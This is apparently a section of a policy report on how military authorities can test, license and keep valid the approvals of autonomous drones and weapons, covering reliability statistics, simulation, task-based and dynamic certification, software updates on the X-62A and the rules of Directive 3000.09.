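In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

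One way developers have tried to get around these numbers is to plot how quickly a program improves as they correct its faults, then extend the curve. The Department of Defense recommends such growth curves for autonomous systems, though it warns that most of the models leave out changes in the environment. Butler and Finelli tried the method on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would reach the one-in-a-billion goal after correcting 23 faults. Finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

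Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Two versions would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. An authority that assumed independence would then estimate about three system failures in 100 million hours, when the real rate was more than 300 times higher.

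Fast testing helps only when the system makes decisions rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a controller that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but a program that makes one decision a day needs about 16 months. A drone chooses a landing site less often than it adjusts its flight controls, so fast testing helps more with that choice. Butler and Finelli add that less frequent decisions usually take longer to compute, and that testers have to check whether each answer is right.

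This arithmetic still holds, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify is relatively modest. Licensing partly avoids this problem, because the authority can choose missions for which modest reliability is enough. Suppose a falling drone would hit someone once in 10,000 crashes over empty desert and once in 50 over a town. If the drone crashes once in 1,000 flights, it hits someone on one flight in 10 million over the desert and one in 50,000 over the town. The authority could license the desert flights on evidence that testers can actually collect. Restricting missions helps less with a weapon, because a wrong identification may kill people wherever the weapon is allowed to fire.

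### What simulation and earlier evidence can save

A thousand computers simulating flight in real time can complete 300,000 flight hours in less than two weeks. But those hours measure only the simulated drone's failure rate. Suppose that in one of every 500 real flights among trees, the drone meets a kind of gust that the simulator cannot produce, and crashes. A million simulated flights without a crash would not reveal this. Testers would need about 1,500 real flights among trees to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such crash.

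Simulation works better for studying dangers that engineers already know about. In their companion volume, Tate and colleagues recommend importance sampling, in which engineers make a rare event common in the simulator and then correct the result for the event's true frequency. If a severe gust occurs on one flight in 10,000 and destroys the drone 5 percent of the time, ordinary simulation produces about one crash in 200,000 flights. If engineers put a gust into every flight, they will see about 50 crashes in 1,000 flights. They can then multiply that 5 percent crash rate by 1/10,000 to get the same answer with far less computing. The answer can be only as accurate as the gust frequency, which has to come from weather records.

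Earlier flights can also count toward a new license. An authority might count each flight in light wind as half a flight in strong wind, so that 2,995 earlier successes reduce the number of new ones needed from 2,995 to 1,498. Someone has to justify giving half credit. It might be reasonable over flat terrain, where the drone makes the same decisions in either wind, but among obstacles the right credit could be zero, as the drift example shows.

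Testing components separately may also reduce costs. If the drone fails only when one of its four components fails, and each component fails on fewer than one flight in 4,000, the whole drone fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Showing this takes about 12,000 successful trials per component. That is more trials in total, but they may be far cheaper on a laboratory bench than in the air. This calculation excludes failures that appear only when the components work together, so the authority would still want flights of the complete drone. A proof can rule out one kind of failure, such as a crash of the navigation program, but it doesn't show anything about the others.

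Field records are most useful when they are detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with logs that record when software failed but not how. An assessor who uses such logs has to include that uncertainty in any claim about future reliability. Suppose a fleet logs three failures in 10,000 hours. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures is about 7.8 per 10,000 hours if all three were dangerous and 3 if none were. A cautious authority that cannot tell how many were dangerous has to use the higher figure. Porter and colleagues therefore want systems built with equipment to record data about themselves during exercises and missions.

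They also suggest a method, modeled on how hospitals train doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. Developers train the system in all its skills, but the authority licenses only the least risky one, under supervision. In the field, the system records what it would have done with the others. An armed drone might at first only take photographs and log each moment when it would have fired. If reviewers find no error in 2,995 representative decisions, that provides the same statistical support as the same result in 2,995 live trials of the decision, without putting anyone in danger. The method cannot show what would have happened next, such as how the enemy would have reacted to the first shot. It also depends on reviewers being able to tell from the recording what the right decision was.

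### Driving tests for machines

Compared with these numbers, a driving test is very short. Half an hour without a serious error shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the driver makes fewer than six such errors an hour. The test works because examiners already know a lot about the applicants. People who can read one stop sign can read another that is half covered in snow. They recognize a child in a costume, they expect someone to run after a ball, and they want to stay alive. The minimum age adds some assurance of maturity, which is why a 12-year-old who drives well still cannot get a license.

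A neural network may pass a test without having the abilities that a person who passed it would have. Cummings shows a case in which a network identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in normal positions but failed when they were in unusual ones. A person who knows what a bus looks like will recognize it on its side, and overturned vehicles are common in battle. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but an examiner still cannot assume that a machine that recognizes objects in normal positions will recognize them in unusual ones, and has to test both.

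Cummings wants to adapt part of the human licensing process to machines. In the interview *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), she called for driverless cars to pass vision tests before using public roads, because their perception was "deeply flawed." A person's eye test needs only a few rows of letters, since poor eyesight blurs everything. A neural network's errors are less predictable, so its test would need to cover many more cases. Even 50 kinds of object in 20 positions and ten kinds of weather make 10,000 combinations.

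For autonomous weapons that pursue moving or unexpected targets, Cummings proposes requiring proof that they perform significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at respecting the rules of engagement. If trained crews misidentify one vehicle in 100, a system needs 299 correct identifications in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is lower. Measuring the crews' real error rate may be harder, because crews on a quiet test range do better than crews under fire. Cummings describes how US fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind that accident.

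One objection to any examination is that developers will train their systems to pass it. Examiners can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret and changing them. In Fortune (2024), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan proposes a basic competency test for self-driving cars, which should be easy for companies confident enough to deploy them widely. Such a test mainly catches bad systems, so failing it is a good reason to refuse a license, but applicants who pass must still provide stronger evidence. Liu notes that Europe and China already require third-party tests, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

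Another objection concerns graduated licenses, which let new drivers take on harder conditions as they gain experience. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle concluded in a 2015 white paper for UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation institute, that self-driving cars, unlike people, do not benefit from gradual exposure, as *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports. Software that is not updated does not improve over a year of easy driving, but the people who decide about it learn more about it in that year, and the developers can correct what went wrong. Sivak and Schoettle accept wider licenses for improved models. According to CIO's *Will self-driving cars have to pass road tests*, new technology could qualify a model to drive in any weather or at any hour, and tests should include hazards such as flooded underpasses and fallen power lines.

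Machines are easier to examine than human drivers in one respect. Every copy of the same frozen software makes the same decisions from the same inputs, so testers can examine thousands of copies at once and apply the result to the whole fleet. But unlike one driver's bad habits, a hidden fault is also in every copy, so a fault that appears in the first snowfall could disable every drone in the region at once.

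The philosophers Alex John London and David Danks instead propose staged approval like that for new drugs, as Carnegie Mellon University reports. This suits neural networks better than an examiner's assumptions about people, because drug regulators do not assume that a new compound resembles old ones. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. If so, that is also a reason for care, because soldiers who hear that a vehicle has "passed its driving test" may credit it with abilities that nobody examined.

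### Task-based certification

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, a method close to licensure and much like the way military trainees earn their qualifications. Testers assess whether the system can perform a task that its mission needs, instead of checking each written requirement separately. They divide the task into smaller ones, choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and run realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events. The authority can then approve only the tasks the system performs well.

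Dividing a task makes faults easier to find, but high success rates on the parts can make a system look more reliable than it is on the whole task. If a reconnaissance mission has six steps and the drone completes each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 74 percent of its missions. Testers therefore also need to run trials of the whole mission.

The guidebook also recommends using as a baseline the standards that human operators already meet. For example, the Navy's rules for qualifying helicopter pilots could provide a baseline for landing at an unprepared site. The department cautions that a relevant human standard may not exist, that some standards depend on expert opinion, and that existing standards may not fit new kinds of capability. It was still developing its tools for this when it published the guidebook.

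It lists four drawbacks of task-based certification itself:

- Realistic scenarios and suitable measures are complex and slow to develop.
- The work may require a lot of simulation, test facilities and expert time.
- Judging performance can be subjective, especially when a task involves complex decisions.
- The method assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, which some systems do not need to do.

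Subjectivity is probably the most serious of these problems for a certifier, because money does not remove it. Two experienced officers may watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone searched the area well. Agreeing on a scoring rule beforehand helps, but the rule has to capture what the officers know. The department also sets no minimum number of scenarios, so a certificate could be based on 30 successful trials or 3,000. Thirty successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent.

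The department says the method is gaining prominence but names no fielded system certified with it. Tate and colleagues proposed evidence-based licensure and gave only imaginary examples. Some existing practice is similar. Cummings considers the Tomahawk cruise missile acceptable only for fixed, well-mapped targets, which it can hit more accurately than a pilot can. This limits the missile to certain missions and conditions, much as a license would, but she does not describe an authority approving its use in stages as evidence accumulated.

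## Keeping an approval valid after learning, updates and changed conditions

An authority approves one version of a system for certain conditions. If either the system or the conditions change, some of the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply:

| Evidence | After retraining | After a change to the vehicle or sensors | In new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a network | Lapses, because the weights differ | Still true of the network, but a proof about the moving vehicle may fail | Still true, but may not cover the inputs that now occur |
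| Test results | Describe the old version | Describe the old vehicle | Describe the old conditions |
| Performance envelope | May be too wide or too narrow | May be too wide or too narrow | May omit a condition that now matters |
| Runtime monitor | Usually still valid | Needs new analysis | Valid for the limits it enforces, if its sensors still work |

The monitor's guarantee remains valid after developers retrain the main controller because it does not depend on how that controller works. With the Guardrails filter of Singletary and colleagues, for instance, developers could install a new network without repeating the safety analysis, as long as the network's commands do not jump abruptly. They would still need to test the new network's performance, and they would have to repeat the safety analysis if new equipment made the aircraft heavier.

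### Reusing an old proof

Engineers can sometimes extend a proof to a retrained network without starting again. The two-unit network in the earlier example was:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

With both inputs between −1 and 1, y never exceeds 2, and the engineers had to keep it below 3. Suppose retraining raises the weight on x1 from 1 to 1.2 in both units. The input to each ReLU changes by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a change, so y changes by at most 0.4. The new maximum is at most 2.4, which proves that y stays below 3 without splitting the problem into cases again.

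If the weight rises to 1.6, the same method gives a bound of 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, which is too high. No proof exists, because the network actually outputs 3.2 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

This is incremental re-verification, and it works best when the change is small and the old proof left a wide margin. In a deep network, small changes can grow from layer to layer, and retraining may alter every weight, so the bound on their effect is often too loose to be useful. In 2016 Tate and colleagues called for designs that let engineers verify a system incrementally as it evolves. For conventional software, where AI can now write much of the proof, it may take less work to prove the whole program again.

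### Learning in the field

The Department of Defense says in its 2025 guidebook that online learning is not yet widespread, and that test results for a system that uses it describe the system only as it was when tested.

The amount of testing a system needs depends on what can change in it. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with an engine. If the engine adjusts its fuel mixture to the temperature by a fixed rule, ordinary tests are enough. If it revises that rule as it records its fuel consumption, testers have to examine it at several levels of experience and also test how it revises the rule. If it also keeps refining its method of revision, it may develop behavior that traditional tests do not reveal.

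Even a sensible adaptation can break the terms of a license. Tate and colleagues describe an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing, so it learns to brake more gently and use more runway. Suppose it touches down at 70 meters per second. Braking at 3 meters per second squared, it stops in 70²/(2 × 3), or about 817 meters. At 2 meters per second squared, it needs 1,225 meters. The longer stop is harmless on the long runway where the aircraft learned this, but on a 1,000-meter runway it would run off the end.

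One remedy is to limit what the system may learn. The license could require braking of at least 2.5 meters per second squared, which stops the aircraft in 980 meters. But the aircraft then couldn't brake more gently on long runways, where doing so would reduce brake wear. The limits also have to work in combination. If the aircraft also learns to touch down at 75 meters per second, it needs 1,125 meters to stop at the minimum permitted braking.

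Another remedy is to retest the system, either on a schedule or when there are signs that its behavior has changed. A monthly test could leave a dangerous change undetected for almost a month. Tate and colleagues suggest that a monitor could compare the system's decisions with a normative oracle and trigger a recall if they diverge. A drone that makes 200 decisions a day and disagrees with the oracle on 1 percent of them produces about 14 disagreements a week. If the rate rises to 3 percent, it produces about 42, so an alarm set at 25 a week would usually catch the change within a week or so and rarely go off by mistake.

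But this would not catch a drone that has forgotten how to handle something it meets once a year. The Department of Defense warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of a network's original training. The network is especially likely to forget how to handle rare but important situations, because everyday missions give it no practice in them. Regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether a change has broken anything, therefore need to include those situations deliberately.

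If the system's new behavior justifies only a narrower license, its users may be able to reset it to the version the authority originally approved. The old evidence then applies again, but the system loses everything it has learned, so the aircraft's brakes would overheat as before.

Tate and colleagues warn that adversaries might also use low-stakes situations to train a system to behave in a way they can exploit later. For example, an adversary could drive harmless trucks past a patrol drone for weeks until it learns to ignore trucks, then send an armed one.

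Learning also makes copies of a system diverge. If 50 drones each learn from their own missions, a test of one no longer applies to the rest. Armed forces can avoid this by switching off learning in the field and using the data collected there to retrain one common version at a base. But the systems then can't adapt during a mission, an ability the Department of Defense thinks could be a significant advantage against a fast-changing enemy.

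### Retraining between missions

Retraining at a base gives testers a fixed version to examine, but a newer one may soon replace it. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a form of warfare whose pace depends more on software than on hardware, and in which armed forces gain new capabilities quickly by changing code. Directive 3000.09 also encourages speed by requiring tests to confirm that forces can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data.

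Statistical evidence accumulates much more slowly. The drone in the licensing example needed 2,995 flights without a failure, or about 300 days of testing. If its developers release a new version every two weeks, testers can fly each one only 140 times, enough to rule out failure rates above about one in 47. To claim a lower failure rate, they have to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

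A better average score is a weak argument for keeping an approval valid after a network is updated. Suppose the old version misidentifies 100 of 10,000 recorded vehicles and the new version misidentifies 80. The new version might have corrected 60 of the old mistakes and added 40 new ones. Operators who had learned when to distrust the old version would be unprepared for those 40. Testers can find them by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every case where the outputs differ. This takes little effort, but it covers only situations that someone has recorded.

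Tate and colleagues point out that every design change takes a "double effort", one to make the change and another to license the result, perhaps with different limits. Changes to the requirements are especially disruptive, because they can undermine the arguments behind the system's existing certificates.

Code isolation also reduces this work, according to the Department of Defense. Testers can thoroughly examine changes to the flight controls and do only a limited check of changes to noncritical software, such as a program that formats reports. Isolating the code takes time and money at the start.

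Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the 2025 guidebook, bases the amount of testing an autonomous weapon needs partly on what changed. After any software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can also require tests of each new or revised operating state, and changes to how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. For the armed drone with transit, search and strike modes, a new "loiter" mode would be a new operating state. Letting the drone go straight from transit to strike would change the transitions without adding a mode, and could be more dangerous.

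This rule suits written decision logic better than neural networks. Retraining the drone's target-recognition network could change which vehicles it attacks without changing any of its modes or transitions. The directive separately requires testing of the AI, but a list of operating states would not help testers identify what to test.

### Evidence about parts and the whole

Tate and colleagues found no established way to combine licenses for parts into a license for the whole system. Such a method would make retesting much cheaper, because a new part would need only its own tests.

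The delivery aircraft shows why keeping an approval valid is difficult. Its controller keeps the aircraft an estimated 56 meters from people, so that position errors of up to 6 meters still leave the required 50. Suppose its developers install a new detector that misses one person in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but has position errors of up to 9 meters. The new detector scores better than the old one on its own test. The controller has not changed, and its proof still holds if errors stay within 6 meters. But the new detector's errors can exceed that limit, so the aircraft can come within 47 meters of someone.

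Engineers would catch this if the detector's certificate had to state its largest position error and the controller's certificate had to state the largest error the controller can tolerate. They would compare 9 with 6 and reject the new detector. This works only for dependencies that somebody has written down. The Department of Defense recommends building systems from replaceable modules, but it warns that modular designs can obscure growing dependencies between components and make the resulting failures hard to diagnose. The authority therefore still needs some tests of the complete aircraft after a change to one part.

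### Software changes on the X-62A

The US Air Force had changed AI software quickly on its X-62A before the jet flew with Guardrails. In December 2022, AI agents flew the jet 12 times in 16 days. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers switched between two programs' algorithms in minutes, and that one team could update its agents using flight data and fly the new versions within hours.

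Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 in a program that led to dogfights with a crewed F-16. Program officials said they had learned to adapt the AI software quickly and upload it to the jet, sometimes in flight. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 per flight, but does not break the total down by update. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed, because retraining can alter every weight without changing any code.

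The published accounts describe the safeguards around changes to the agents more fully than how each change was approved. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams tested their agents in a software simulation, then with real hardware connected to a simulation, before live flight. The jet had a safety trip system, and safety pilots on board could independently disengage the AI. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trip system's design was key to flying updated agents within hours without airworthiness or safety issues.

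Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a collision course would have left the pilots just over a second to react, so they alone would have been a weak safeguard. The team had built up safety with defensive maneuvers before it tried nose-to-nose attacks.

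These flights are good evidence that a test team can update AI software quickly and safely on an aircraft built for the purpose, but weaker evidence that this would work on an uncrewed aircraft in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors, fly in contested environments or face uncooperative adversaries. An uncrewed aircraft would also have no pilot on board to take over.

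### An unchanged system in new conditions

A change in conditions can also make the evidence for an approval inadequate, even if the system itself is unchanged. Its proofs are still valid and its test reports are still accurate, but the enemy may have started covering vehicles with netting, or the commander may have sent the system to another country. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle built for fully marked American roads that has to drive in Britain, on the other side of the road.

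Armed forces have long used equipment in ways its designers did not intend. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. That new use relied on the crews' judgment, whereas testers of an autonomous system have to show that the machine itself can adapt.

One remedy is to have the system check whether its approval still applies. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose giving it models of its own components and of the safety limits from its certification. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the system can detect the fault, stop using that sensor and notify its operator. When it detects that it is leaving the certified limits, or is about to, it tries to keep the problem from getting worse, but it cannot approve itself for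 the new situation.

The drawback is that engineers have to describe the system and its limits precisely enough for software to check. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that wrong data is harder to recognize when it arrives at the normal rate. A new enemy tactic may be harder still to recognize, since the software may classify a covered vehicle as ordinary terrain and trigger no out-of-distribution alarm.

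People therefore have to watch for changes that the system cannot detect. Directive 3000.09 makes the service that owns a weapon responsible for monitoring whether a change in its design or environment calls for more testing. An intelligence report of vehicles under netting could trigger such testing. The authority might then suspend the license where the netting has appeared and keep it in force elsewhere.

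Suspending a system's approval is harmful when commanders most need the system. The Department of Defense warns against using systems in changed conditions where they are no longer viable, but also against failing to use them where they would still be effective. A commander who grounds a reconnaissance drone may have to send soldiers to look instead. A short set of tests aimed at the new condition, followed by a temporary license with closer supervision, could be safer than grounding the drone or ignoring the change.

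### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose making such revisions the normal way to certify a system. The certificate is a list of permitted pairs, each consisting of a use and a context, and the authority revises the list as it learns more. Testing has three stages:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. Engineers check the software and build a model of how the system should behave.
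- **Transitional testing** puts the system into the real world under close control. Testers deliberately look for conditions in which it fails.
- **Confirmatory testing** lets people use the system within its permitted pairs, with significant oversight that testers can gradually reduce.

The system can move back to an earlier stage at any time, and engineers can change the design as well as the permitted uses.

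The main example is a delivery drone that has to land wherever it is if it loses its radio link, with the danger that it lands on a delivery robot. At first nobody knows how often the link will fail, so the model leaves that probability as a variable, p. Suppose a robot is underneath in one landing out of 200, and the authority accepts at most one such accident in 10,000 flights. The condition is:

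p × 1/200 ≤ 1/10,000

p ≤ 0.02

The authority now knows, before any flights, what it has to measure. If the link fails on 1 percent of flights in the suburbs and 10 percent in the city, where buildings block the signal, it can permit flights in the suburbs and refuse them in the city. If later flights show a 3 percent failure rate in the suburbs, it has to withdraw that permission. The designers could get approval for the city by making the drone land only on roofs, where there are no delivery robots, though testers would then have to check for people on roofs.

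Bakirtzis and colleagues compare dynamic certification with the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The agency first allows limited use in restricted settings under careful oversight, then widens the approval as studies and monitoring show that the drug is safe and effective. They call this process an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, but accept that the agency's procedures would not transfer directly to software.

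The comparison with drug approval supports staged approval better than it supports frequent updates. A drug's molecule stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, and a company that changed the molecule could not simply rely on the old trials. Software may change many times over the same period. Another difference is that people in a drug trial agree to take part, while civilians near a military system usually have no such choice.

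A model and its tests can leave out the same danger, so Bakirtzis and colleagues claim too much when they say that dynamic certification has ensured safe behavior once testing and modeling agree. Their example is a simplified grid with one drone and one robot, which illustrates the method but does not show how well it would work for a fleet in combat.

### Testing after acceptance

Tate and colleagues argue that developmental testing "does not (and should not) end" when a system enters service. Learning and upgrades keep producing new versions, which need regression tests. Field data helps testers judge versions still in development, and development tests can reveal faults in versions already in use. Ordinary software also needs continued testing because of upgrades, but learning makes the changes more frequent and harder to predict.

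The Department of Defense reaches a similar conclusion in its guidebook and recommends several kinds of testing after the armed forces accept a system:

- Monitor the fielded system continuously through its logs, transmitted data and users' reports.
- Test it regularly in realistic scenarios, including unusual and difficult ones.
- Have red teams try to exploit its weaknesses or make it fail.
- Analyze the collected data in detail and use the results to improve the system.

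Fielded systems can supply far more data than a test program. If 100 drones each fly once a day, they complete about 3,000 flights in a month, which would take a test program with ten flights a day 300 days. But failures in the field happen on real missions, which is a strong reason to begin with missions where a failure would do little harm.

Combat records can also be misleading. If five of 100 drones do not return, the logs of the other 95 may show no serious fault. The missing five might have been shot down or have flown into a hill, and analysts who leave them out will overestimate the system's reliability. Transmitting data during flight would help, unless the enemy jams the link or uses the signal to find the drone.

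The department acknowledges that testing after acceptance needs a lasting commitment of people, equipment and analysts, may disrupt operations, and creates data that someone has to protect. A log of a drone's mistakes would be valuable to an enemy. The department also notes that contracts may not adequately support continuous testing and that current policy does not always support it. A program that intends to keep its license up to date therefore has to pay for testers, test ranges and access to data as running costs. Tate and colleagues point to Maryland's rules for new drivers, under which an 18-month provisional period restarts after an accident or a traffic violation. An authority could similarly return a system to close supervision after a major software update, until the new version has a record of its own.

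## How military authorities use the three approaches

An autonomous weapon needs several separate approvals before US forces can use it, and no single approval covers everything the weapon does. Proofs, performance envelopes and license-like restrictions serve mainly as evidence for these approvals or as conditions on them.

### Who approves what in the United States

| Step | Who is responsible | Main question |
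|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness or safety clearance | Engineering authorities in the service that owns the system | Is the equipment safe to operate within stated limits? |
| Developmental testing | The developer's testers and independent government testers | Does the system meet its requirements, and what are the risks? |
| Operational testing | The services' operational testers, under the Pentagon's director of operational testing | Can ordinary units use it effectively in realistic conditions? |
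| Legal weapons review | Military lawyers | Can forces use the weapon lawfully? |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Three senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding | Should this autonomous weapon go ahead? |

Unlike the clearance and the reviews, testing produces evidence rather than a decision. Under DoDI 5000.89, the Pentagon's general instruction on testing, developmental testers are to start work while officials are still writing the requirements. The Department of Defense admits that testers have often had little part in writing requirements for traditional systems. It considers their early involvement much more important for autonomous systems, because engineers have to design the means of testing into them.

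Legal reviewers ask whether the law bans the weapon outright and whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. A guided missile can pass this review even though somebody could fire it at a hospital, so passing doesn't show that any particular attack will be lawful.

Unarmed systems need neither the legal weapons review nor the senior review, no matter how autonomous they are. If an autonomous cargo helicopter chose a bad site and landed on someone, only the testers and the engineers who cleared it to fly would have examined its judgment beforehand. Those engineers traditionally assume that a qualified pilot is flying the aircraft.

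### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The three-mode armed drone in the model-checking example is autonomous under this definition, because its operator authorizes an attack while the drone is still searching and the drone then identifies the target itself. If engineers made a fairly small software change so that the operator had to confirm each target after the drone found it, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need review by senior officials.

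The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships. This exemption suits weapons such as the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun from the 1980s that can fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve. A working group helps decide whether the directive applies and whether a program is ready for review.

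The program has to show these officials that it has rigorously checked its hardware and software and tested the weapon realistically. This includes repeated cybersecurity tests and, if the weapon uses AI, tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements." That wording leaves much of the standard to the program, and a weak requirement is easier to meet. The testing rules do not set a maximum failure rate or require a mathematical proof or a runtime monitor. The directive does contain something close to a performance envelope, because a weapon has to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for input.

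The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, the working group and an approval flowchart, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the rules above are from the 2023 version.

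Congress may also put some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and specify criteria for verification and testing. Weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop an attack
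- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be the most useful provision for an authority that licenses weapons in stages, because the authority could use evidence of one program's failures when making decisions about another.

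The bill's prospects are uncertain. The Senate text was still a draft in mid-October. According to the Arms Control Association, the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but give it more discretion.

### The September 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems offers advice and is, in its own words, "not a directive." It matches 15 testing challenges with 29 methods for addressing them, and notes that some of the practices may not suit every program. It applies to systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, from early simulations to use in the field.

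The department treats formal verification, runtime assurance and task-based certification as complementary. Formal verification contributes evidence to an assurance case alongside test results. Runtime assurance also protects the system during tests, so testers can try dangerous situations with less risk. Task-based certification then sets which missions the system may perform, based on the accumulated results. The guidebook has no formula for combining this evidence, and the department acknowledges that judging overall confidence in an assurance case can be difficult.

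It also recommends testing software on a series of substitute aircraft before installing it on the final one. A program might start with simulated physics, move to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then fly on the X-62A. Early mistakes then do little damage, though success on a small, slow drone may not carry over to a fighter.

The guidebook is unfinished. The department planned to publish its chapter on test resources separately and expects to revise the whole document fairly often as methods change.

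The most important exclusion is decision aids that do not physically act. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn explain how these aids differ from autonomous weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). A decision aid recommends possible targets, people decide whether to proceed, and operators then use a weapon that may or may not be autonomous. US Central Command used a decision aid called the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran.

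Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As in the 1999 Belgrade bombing, a weapon that works correctly can still destroy the wrong building. Approving a weapon does not cover the software that recommended its target, though the department has a separate guidebook for testing AI.

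### An assurance case for an armed drone

Suppose an army wants the armed drone to attack armored vehicles in an area of open desert. The main claim is that the drone attacks only lawful targets, only with authorization and only inside the area. The engineers divide it into four smaller claims and, as the guidebook recommends, list what could defeat each one:

| Claim | Approach | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
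|---|---|---|---|
| The software never enables release without a current authorization and a radio link it reports as up | Formal verification | A proof of the repaired design | A delay in detecting a lost link, or code that differs from the design |
| The drone never leaves the area | Performance envelope, enforced by runtime assurance | A proof of the monitor's logic and flight tests of the backup turn | False navigation signals or unexpected wind |
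| In daylight and clear air, the drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armored one | Licensure | 2,995 representative encounters without a mistake | Kinds of vehicle missing from the tests |
| The expected harm to civilians is never excessive in relation to the military advantage | None of the three | A commander's judgment | Too little time or information to judge |

For the second claim, the monitor has to leave the drone room to turn, as in the geofence example. A drone flying at 50 meters per second and banking at 45 degrees, with a half-second delay and a possible position error of 20 meters, has to start turning at least 300 meters from the boundary in calm air. A wind of 10 meters per second toward the boundary would add roughly 90 meters.

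The third claim is less strict than it sounds. If 20 drones each encounter five civilian vehicles a day, or 100 in total, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one wrong identification every ten days. The authority could demand more evidence or require an operator to check each target.

The claims also depend on one another. The 2,995 encounters involved the kinds of vehicle found in the desert, and the monitor keeps the drone there. If false navigation signals led the drone to a nearby town, it would encounter buses and ambulances for the first time, and the evidence about identification would no longer apply. The proof about weapon release would still be valid, but it does not rule out an attack on an ambulance while the authorization is current and the link is up.

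Further testing would not establish the fourth claim. A proof needs a precise specification of "excessive" civilian harm, and reasonable commanders disagree about what counts as excessive. A monitor would have to measure the military advantage of destroying a particular vehicle, which no sensor can do. A record of lawful attacks doesn't show that the next one will be lawful, because the advantage depends on the battle at that moment and the harm depends on who is nearby.

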